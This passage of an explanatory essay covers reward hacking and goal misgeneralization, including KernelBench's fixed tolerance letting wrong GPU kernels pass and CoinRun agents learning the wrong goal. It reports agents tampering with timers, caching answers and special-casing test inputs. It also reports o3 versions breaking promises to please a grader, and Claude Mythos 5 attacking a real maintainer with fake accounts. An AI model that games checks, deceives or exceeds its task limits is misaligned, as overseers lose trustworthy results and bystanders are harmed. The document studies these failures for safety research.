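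If an exploit always needs about 300 rewards, one that occurs once in 10,000 answers and always passes would need about three million answers, roughly 40 times as many as in these runs. This estimate is rough because Lyu and colleagues tested one small model and patterns they already knew about. A larger model may also produce exploits that nobody has listed.

Results from larger models suggest that reinforcement learning can increase exploitation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey calls this comparison suggestive and warns that such rates depend on the tasks and the test set-up.

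Researchers also disagree about whether this training makes models pursue high scores more generally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that others, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain why the results differ.

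### Is a reward really like a wrong operator?

The grading program's error is much narrower than the boat's. `score > 50` is wrong for one mark out of 101, and adding one character fixes it. The program uses the same measure as the examiners, the candidate's mark, and only the pass threshold is wrong. In CoastRunners, the measure itself differs from the goal throughout the game, so the fault isn't in a comparison operator. However many points the boat earns by circling, it still isn't racing. OpenAI describes such rewards as "imperfect but easily measured proxies" for what people want, and a proxy can fail anywhere in its range.

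This objection is right about most repairs. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs after blocking the pattern that had taken hold first. Another pattern took its place, with a delay of only 10 training steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. The brick task shows why it is hard to rule out every exploit. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue one. A designer who forgets one of these conditions leaves room for another exploit.

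After the boat case, OpenAI suggested learning the reward from people's judgements, which avoids writing such a list. But the learned reward can be wrong too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but earned approval by hovering between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The contrast is weaker for other faults, because a tiny slip in a reward can do damage across its whole range. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports such a bug. The researchers were training a language model to write text with positive sentiment, using a score of roughly this form:

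(how positive the text is) − (penalty for drifting away from natural language)

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, because the penalty for unnatural language would have become a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still had a reason to write natural language. It learned to write fluent text that was as negative as possible, which the researchers called "maximally bad output". Correcting the signs is as easy as changing `>` to `>=`, but the mistake affected every text the model wrote. The fault in the brick task was also a slip, and measuring from a different point would have prevented that exploit.

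A proxy can also be right about nearly everything people try and still fail on a behaviour they haven't tried. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines a proxy as impossible to game if no change in behaviour can raise its score while lowering the true reward. The paper shows that useful proxies of this kind always exist if the agent can choose only from a finite set of behaviours. For example, if a boat can only win the race, finish late or stop halfway, a score that ranks these three in the right order is safe to use. If the boat can also circle in the lagoon, the same score becomes unsafe.

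The two cases are similar in that the computer applies each rule exactly, and each rule matches its author's intention in the cases the author considered. A code reviewer who didn't know what the rules were for could approve "the bottom face is high enough" as easily as `score > 50`, because neither looks wrong by itself.

Boundary testing works less well here. Marks lie on a scale, so a tester who knows the threshold can try 49, 50 and 51, but a robot's possible movements have no such order, and nobody knows in advance which ones are next to the fault. The audit by Lyu and colleagues can partly replace boundary testing. It measures, before training, how often a model produces each known pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Because it checks only known patterns, it would have missed the circling boat unless somebody had already thought of circling.

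## A fixed error tolerance that lets wrong GPU programs pass

The boat in CoastRunners earned points without racing because its score measured something other than progress. A score can also fail because it measures the right thing too coarsely. This happens on some problems in KernelBench, a Stanford University benchmark of 250 problems in which language models write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

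Each problem includes a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The model has to write a kernel (a program that runs in parallel on the GPU) to do the same calculation faster. KernelBench runs both programs on random inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs are close enough, it calculates how many times faster the kernel is.

In *KernelBench*, an early post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the benchmark's creators described GPU programming as a task with "strong verification mechanisms and clear feedback signals". These features also make the task attractive for training. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) notes that verdicts from such checks are now used to rank models publicly and as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a fault in the check can become a fault in a reward function.

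### Absolute and relative tolerance

The check can't require identical outputs, because correct programs often round differently. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them in reverse order gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in whatever order is fast. KernelBench therefore accepts an output if every number in it satisfies

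|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

Here *a* is the number from the new program and *b* is the number from the reference program, so the left side is the size of the error. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance. The relative tolerance, rtol, is an allowance in proportion to the correct value. KernelBench sets both to 10⁻⁴ for numbers stored in 32 bits and to 10⁻² for numbers stored in 16 bits, which are less precise. With 10⁻², the formula allows these errors:

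| Correct value | Allowed error | Allowed error as a share of the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | about 1% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 101% |
| 0.0000025 | 0.010000025 | about 400,000% |

The absolute allowance is needed when the correct value is exactly 0. The relative allowance is then also 0, so without the absolute allowance, a program that returned 10⁻⁹ because of rounding would fail. But when the correct value is 0.01 or less, the absolute allowance is large enough to accept 0 as an answer.

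### A softmax of all zeros

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes the check on 4 of the 60 problems they examined. The most extreme case is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total.

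KernelBench's softmax problem has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. Softmax turns each row into shares that add up to 1, so the average share is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, which keeps even the largest share to about 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. A program that returns 0 everywhere passes, because its typical error is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the check allows just over 0.01, about 4,000 times as much. A program that returns 0.01 everywhere would also pass, although each of its rows would add up to about 3,932 instead of 1.

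| Problem | Largest correct value | Do zeros pass at 10⁻⁴? | Do zeros pass at 10⁻²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.00000402 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.0000398 | yes | yes |
| Minimum of a list | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

The fault is in the tolerance constant, which suits outputs of around 1 but is far too large for outputs of a few millionths. Replacing ≤ with < would change nothing, because the operator matters only when an error exactly equals the limit, and here the errors are thousands of times smaller. Boundary value analysis would only confirm that the check works as written.

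No single constant would suit every problem, because the right tolerance depends on both the operation and the size of the problem. *MKEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating kernels, measured how far correct GPU programs differ from a reference. With 16-bit numbers, the largest error was about 0.00003 for softmax and 0.5 for matrix multiplication. Even 0.00003 would be too loose an absolute tolerance for softmax on rows of 393,216 values, because it is several times the largest correct output.

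METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, had already noticed outputs that were too small for the tolerance when it re-evaluated KernelBench for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). It removed 43 problems for this and other reasons, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. The lab repaired many problems in response. It also enlarged dozens that ran in microseconds, too quickly to time properly. The enlarged ReLU problem has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. The softmax problem has the same dimensions, so the lab probably lengthened its rows in the same revision.

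If so, a change that improved the timing also weakened the correctness check, because longer rows have smaller softmax values and a fixed tolerance then allows a larger relative error. Du and colleagues calculated that an error of 39% can pass when a softmax row has 64 entries. With 393,216 entries, the error can be thousands of times the correct value and still pass.

### Two wrong programs with good scores

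Agarwal and colleagues found that two of their own programs had passed because of this fault. One scored 1.741 times the baseline speed on KernelBench. It divided each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk instead of the whole row, so each chunk added up to 1 and each row to 384. A typical output value was about 0.001, which is 384 times too large, but the error was still well within the tolerance of 0.01. The researchers treated this as their best result for two days. They don't explain what made them look again, but adding up a single row would have exposed the mistake.

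The other program scored 283 times the baseline speed, but it had written only 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026. The researchers investigated it only because the speed was physically impossible. A softmax program has to read every input and write every output at least once. For this problem, that means moving about 6.4 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which takes roughly 4 milliseconds at the 1.5 terabytes per second that the researchers consider achievable on their hardware. A correct program could be 283 times faster than the baseline only if the baseline took more than a second.

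Stanford's lab recommends comparing every result with such a hardware limit. This comparison catches a program that skips nearly all the work, but the chunked program would probably pass because a speed of 1.741 times the baseline is plausible.

KernelBench also checks for cheating by looking for calls to ready-made library routines. Neither program made any, so both passed this check.

Nobody had trained the models against the tolerance, and the chunked program looks like an ordinary programming mistake. But a program that skips part of a calculation often runs faster. Anyone who keeps the fastest accepted program, as in best-of-*n* selection, is therefore more likely to select a wrong one.

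### Measuring error against the size of the output

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the fixed allowance with two relative measures. The first is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared correct values, and it must be below 2%. The second is the largest single error divided by the largest correct value, and it must be below 5%. An output of all zeros scores 100% on both. The chunked program's typical error is 383 times the correct value, so it scores about 38,000%.

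Using both measures helps because a few missing numbers barely affect a total over a large output. A program that got everything right except for zeros in 0.04% of the places, about 157 per row, would score 2% on the overall measure. Its largest single error would be more than half the largest correct value, so the other measure would reject it. Neither measure is reliable when an output mixes very large and very small numbers, because the small ones can be completely wrong without much effect on either score.

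The researchers also check how much of the output a program has written and test properties that any correct answer must have, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. They report that the relative measures and these two checks would each have caught both wrong programs.

Relative measures of error can mislead near zero. The researchers' own relative check once divided by values as small as 10⁻¹², which made three correct programs appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. If the correct answer is always zero, no measure of error can catch a program that skips the calculation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed three KernelBench problems because their steps cancel out completely, so a program that returns zeros without calculating anything is correct.

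Agarwal and colleagues nearly repeated the original fault. They wrote DLRM-Bench, a set of 12 new problems based on recommendation systems, in KernelBench's format. In the first draft, the starting values of one problem were so small that its largest output was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the 16-bit tolerance. An output of all zeros would have failed, but only because of the few largest numbers. After they corrected the starting values, the largest output of every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance. They had just documented this fault in someone else's benchmark, which suggests that designers should calculate the margin for every problem instead of relying on judgement.

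### When agents work against the checker

In *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's researchers let AI agents submit programs repeatedly to a checker and improve them over several rounds. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for exploiting the evaluation:

| What the program did | Submissions rejected |
|---|---|
| calculated with less precision than the problem required | 259 |
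| interfered with the timer | 134 |
| did work where the timer could not register it | 100 |
| stored a correct answer and reused it | 67 |
| other exploits | 29 |

Agarwal and colleagues found two exploits of the tolerance in 879 evaluations, about 0.2%. The gap between this rate and NVIDIA's doesn't measure the effect of optimisation, because they reported one kind of fault that only a few problems allowed, while NVIDIA looked for many kinds. A programmer could easily apply softmax to a chunk instead of a row by mistake, but is unlikely to interfere with a timer by accident. Lower precision is harder to classify, since NVIDIA allows it on some problems if the result stays within a tight tolerance.

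An exploit that gets past the checker can also spread to later rounds, because each new group of agents can start from the programs the checker accepted in the previous round.

Models can also exploit a test without repeated feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models five independent attempts at each KernelBench problem, with no chance to revise. The prompt showed how the test inputs were made. One problem was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, and GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned any input with the test's dimensions unchanged. It scored 374 times the baseline speed. The program calculated ReLU properly for inputs of any other size, so the shortcut is unlikely to have been an accident.

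To catch such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues added inputs that were three times as large, a hundred times smaller, or negative. On 11.6% of the problems, these tests alone rejected at least one model's program that had passed the original check. This isn't a cheating rate, because a problem counted even if only one of the seven models failed, and some failures came from numerical errors rather than shortcuts.

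The best model's average speed also fell, from 1.43 times the baseline to 0.88, but exploits explain only part of the drop. The researchers had also switched on a hardware feature that made the baseline faster. On problems that chain several operations together, that change lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs then lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85.

### How far stronger checkers help

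The checker in *KernelBench-Verified* still uses a fixed tolerance, 10⁻³ for 32-bit numbers. Scaling or negating the inputs changes the individual softmax shares, but they still add up to 1. On rows of 393,216 values, the largest correct share under any of the four sets of inputs is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, far below the tolerance, so an output of all zeros would pass with every set.

Du and colleagues used mutation testing to measure what such checkers miss. They planted 7,384 detectable faults in correct GPU programs and applied KernelBench's check with a tolerance of 10⁻². The check missed 16.9% of the faults, including 8.7% of the arithmetic faults and 78.6% of the precision faults.

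It also missed 22.9% of the boundary faults, many of which occur when a program divides its data into blocks and must handle a partly filled block at the end. A row of 393,216 elements divides exactly into blocks of 1,024, so the code for a partial block would never run, whereas a row of 393,217 would test it.

Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because writing a program for one size is a legitimate way to make it faster. Du and colleagues object that tests at fixed sizes can't detect whole groups of faults. KernelBench doesn't specify whether a program has to work at other sizes. A reasonable rule would allow a program to reject other sizes but not to return wrong numbers for them.

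Du and colleagues detected 98% of the planted faults with only two well-chosen inputs per problem, and 94.8% of faults they had not used to choose the inputs. Making inputs more extreme doesn't work as well. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the result is small but the rounding errors are not, so a correct program can fail. The researchers' reconstruction of one published method for generating test inputs rejected correct programs 107 times.

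This is a general problem with fixed tolerances, because a limit loose enough for the hardest inputs is too loose for the others. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, examined the history of 11 software libraries and estimated that engineers loosened limits about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test allowed an absolute error of 10,000. Engineers likely favor loosening because a false alarm interrupts somebody's work, while a fault that passes the test may go unnoticed.

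Shi's alternative calculates how much rounding error a correct program could make in each number of the output, given the actual input. It detected 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct programs. Checking typically took about 83 times as long as running the program, but still only 5 to 14 milliseconds. Somebody also has to specify where the program may round and to what precision, which is more detail than KernelBench provides.

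Some properties can be checked without an error tolerance. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran such checks on 2,638 programs that another system had accepted, and 39.5% failed at least one. Most of those failures involved inputs that contained infinities or "not a number", a marker for an undefined result. The reference programs passed these values on, but the faulty ones replaced them with ordinary numbers. Without the test that uses these inputs, the failure rate drops to 8.7%.

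The researchers concede that the programs' authors may never have meant to support such inputs, but they count the failures because each program was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for its reference. This standard makes sense for software that people will use, since the replacement can hide an error during training. But 8.7% is the fairer measure of how often the programs get ordinary calculations wrong.

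AI agents can also do some of the repairs. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one agent attack a checker and another patch each weakness the first one found. They kept a patch only if a legitimate solution passed the patched checker. On KernelBench, this reduced the success rate of attacks based on published exploits from 62% to 0%.

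The researchers measured that result on only one problem, matrix multiplication, and counted an attack as successful only if it scored at least 12 times the baseline speed. The chunked softmax program scored 1.741, so it would not have counted. The six kinds of defence they list in the final checker all leave the tolerance unchanged, so an output of all zeros might still pass on the softmax problem.

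The patched checker also rejected every legitimate solution in the researchers' sample. They had tested each patch with a reference solution that didn't load GPU code in the usual way, so nobody noticed when a patch blocked the usual method. After an agent relaxed two of the defences, the checker accepted 92% to 98% of legitimate solutions, depending on the model, and still stopped the attacks.

On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, the loop reduced successful attacks without hints from 39% to 17%, but acceptance of legitimate solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%.

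Another approach is to test a program where people would use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) inserts generated programs into real AI software and measures the accuracy and speed of the whole system. Faking a speedup is harder for a whole system than for a single kernel, but testing this way takes much more work per task, and the benchmark has only 31 tasks. Somebody still has to set a tolerance for how much accuracy the system may lose.

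The tolerance fault is therefore fairly easy to fix, and relative measures catch its worst cases with little extra work. Stopping exploits in general is much harder. Stanford's lab reports that new exploits appear after it patches the known ones, and Zhong and colleagues' loop can block only the attacks that its attacking agent finds.

Shi points out that a checker that accepts all correct outputs must accept a faulty program's output whenever a correct program could have produced it on the same input. Better inputs may expose the fault, but only if the difference is visible to the checker. In one Terminal Bench task, for example, an agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but an ordinary deletion looks exactly the same from inside the test environment.

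## When the rule is right and the trained system learns something else

Better rewards and stricter checkers improve the written rule, but a trained system can go wrong even when that rule is correct. Two different behaviours may earn the same reward in training. The system can then learn the one its designers didn't want, and nobody notices until the situation changes. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The system is still competent in the new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward described.

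### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether trained agents can handle levels they haven't seen. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

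Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels, giving it 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. It learned to reach the coin competently. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

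Running to the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same 10 points in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal. The two goals differ only when somebody moves the coin, just as `score >= 50` and `score > 49` differ only at scores such as 49.5. Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce a goal that is easier to learn, and running right is apparently easier to learn than seeking a coin.

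In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, but this result is misleading because a character that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the researchers thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. When they watched the trained agent play, it ran straight past coins that were not in its way.

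### How much variety training needs

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more of them reduced it further.

That is a surprisingly small change. Suppose an agent that always runs right picks up a moved coin 59% of the time. If 2,000 of 100,000 levels have a moved coin, it misses about 820 coins and loses less than 1% of the available points. Evidently a small difference in reward can be enough for training to change what the agent learns, but there has to be some difference.

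The training levels don't have to include every position either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within an area around the corner, the agent still relied partly on location until the area was quite large.

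Training levels also have to vary in the right way. CoinRun's designers generated levels with many layouts and difficulties to prevent agents from memorising them, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had designed their experiment to separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of running right. A designer who has not thought of running right as a possible goal has no particular reason to move the coin.

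In another of their mazes, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is an error only if the designers wanted lines. If they had never considered whether colour or shape mattered, there was no intended choice, and the training algorithm determined which one the agent made.

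A system can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't match the reward perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues built a game in which the agent earns points for opening chests and uses up one key for each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although keys earned nothing by themselves.

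### A goal that no line of code states

Somebody who suspects an error in the grading program can find the line `score > 50` and correct it. In CoinRun, the line that gives 10 points for the coin is already correct. The agent is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted in training, so it has no "run right" instruction to correct. To repair the agent, the designers have to change the training levels, train it again, and test whether it has learned the right goal.

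They also have to work out the learned goal from behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits more than one goal. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to run to the wall that ends each level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports the view that it had learned to run right.

The agent also had a second part, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The two parts had therefore learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin. "The goal" of a trained system is a convenient description of its behaviour and may not correspond to any single thing inside it.

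A system that fails a test may have learned the wrong goal, or it may lack skill. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing how probable the system's moves are if it is pursuing some goal with how probable they are if it is following a fixed pattern without one. In a small grid, they moved the goal, and the agent went to the old location. Its path was several million times more probable if it was pursuing a goal than if it was following a fixed pattern. When they instead moved the starting point of an agent that had memorised one route, it got stuck, and the same calculation gave only a 6.7% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The method is impractical for large systems because nobody can list all the goals they might have.

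A simpler way to tell a wrong goal from a wrong reward is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. The circling boat in CoastRunners scored well, so its reward was at fault. The CoinRun agent scores badly when it runs past the coin, so its reward was right. Kenton and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so by their definition the CoinRun levels made the specification faulty. Treating only the reward as the specification is more useful for repairs, because designers can then tell whether to change the reward or the levels.

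### Learning what the grader rewards

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, often using an automatic grader to score their answers. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. Its behaviour is the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking and compare it directly to the coin in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

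In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A test that open is unreliable because a capable model may recognise it. The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader. They trained it on thousands of fictional documents they had written, such as news articles, meeting transcripts and style guides. Some claimed that the grader rewarded one coding style, for example double quotation marks around text. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how an AI model behaved, so the model could not copy an example.

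Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough. If a model starts using double quotation marks after reading that the grader rewards them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers found exactly this kind of inference in early trials. So they gave each model two conflicting preferences and trained a second copy on the reverse. The measure is:

(share of double quotes when the grader prefers double and users prefer single) − (share of double quotes when the grader prefers single and users prefer double)

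If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and the users a gap of zero.

The researchers tested four versions of o3 from one training run, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

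They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse | Difference |
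|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Telling the late version that the grader rewarded finished tasks barely changed how often it broke its promise, because the rate was already high before it had seen any documents. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty changed the rate a lot. One plausible reading is that training had already taught it that the grader rewarded finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

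To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that cheat on programming tests. The average gap was 86 points in the one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of one model than for determining which party a model favours overall.

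The trend in o3 was clear on short programming problems and on the promise test, but mixed on two other sets of tasks. All the versions came from a single training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also warn that a negative result may only mean that the documents didn't work, and this applies to the later attempt on Olmo 3, which found no such effect. The evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking is fairly good, but nobody has shown how common it is.

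If following the grader is common among models, it will be harder to fix than the fault in CoinRun. Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped because an agent that just ran to the right then earned fewer points. A model that follows its grader earns full points however varied the training tasks are, because the grader awards the points. When the grader makes a mistake, such a model even scores higher than one that does what the developers want.

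### When a model can state the intention but doesn't follow it

The CoinRun agent had no concept of what its designers wanted. A modern language model can usually explain what a person means by an instruction, but it can still fail to act accordingly. In one transcript that the researchers selected as an example, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated broken commitments as failures, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and carried it out.

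An incident in July 2026 gives more systematic evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

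In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this caused no real-world harm. The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether a simple factual error explained this by replaying the situation with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the internet. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into this summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer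 and the limits of its task.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the additions did not reduce how often it attacked, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. A factual error can't be the whole explanation, because correcting it changed the model's answers but not its actions.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section that told the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Developers would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

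Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this discrepancy depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the discrepancy was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. The newest Anthropic model in the comparison, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised that they were testing its alignment.

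In many of the runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people. Depending on the model, such reasoning appeared in 11% to 57% of those runs. When Mythos 5 discussed whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files, so the file is not evidence either way. All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have supported both conclusions. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the mistakes consistently favoured continuing with the task.

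The replays were simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as simulated was right, and the researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. But Mythos 5 had also claimed the maintainer was simulated in July, when the maintainer was real, so it wasn't detecting simulations when it reached the same conclusion in the replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, the failure resembles CoinRun, where good behaviour in one set of situations did little to predict behaviour in another. Confirming this explanation would require details of how Anthropic trained the model. Whatever the cause, asking a model whether an action is acceptable is a poor test of whether it will take that action.

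### Rules and judgment in instructions for AI models

Suppose somebody asks an AI assistant to free up disk space by deleting duplicate photos. The assistant finds a folder called "backup" with a copy of every photo. The literal instruction covers the backup, but the user almost certainly wants to keep it. The developer could forbid the assistant from deleting anything in a backup folder, but another user may have named theirs "old laptop". An assistant with good judgment would leave either folder alone, or ask the user.

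OpenAI makes the general case for judgment in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version was meant to include every reason a model should refuse a request. The revision of 29 October 2026 puts more weight on understanding what people want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they will meet situations that their instructions don't address, so they need to understand human intentions and values while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

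OpenAI's revised Model Spec rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and caring about those affected. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style and adds a section on how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants. The Spec still has firm safety boundaries and an order of authority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

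The argument for judgment is strong when nobody can list the cases in advance. The programmers who wrote speeding-ticket software had trouble listing the circumstances in which a police officer would let a driver go.

The case for fixed rules is that people can predict what a system will do and check whether it did it. For example, if an agent may connect only to the machines on a list, it is clear for every machine whether a connection is allowed. A tester can try one machine on the list and one that isn't, and ordinary software can block a forbidden connection regardless of the model's reasoning. Predictability also matters to the public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for "a clear public framework" for how AI systems should behave, which is less useful if readers can't tell from it what a model will do.

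Judgment is harder to check because there is often no agreed right answer to compare it with, and the model's own explanation may not help. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged a model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

The AISI replays mostly support fixed rules for actions that could seriously harm other people. Sixteen additions that should have led a model with good judgment to stop had no effect on how often the model attacked, while a plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks. Some attacks continued because a model interprets a written instruction and may not follow it, whereas a computer executes a comparison such as `score >= 50` exactly. AISI therefore says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

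The wording of a rule matters as well. "Do not attack real people" depends on the model's judgment of who is real, which Mythos 5 got wrong. Other software can check whether a model has followed "Connect only to the machines on this list," but that rule also blocks harmless connections that nobody thought to include. This is acceptable in a hacking test, but a similar list of permitted actions would make an everyday assistant nearly useless.

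When developers rely on a model's judgment, they need to show it what good judgment looks like in difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in detail and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict. These examples have the same weakness as testing the exam program only at 30 and 70.

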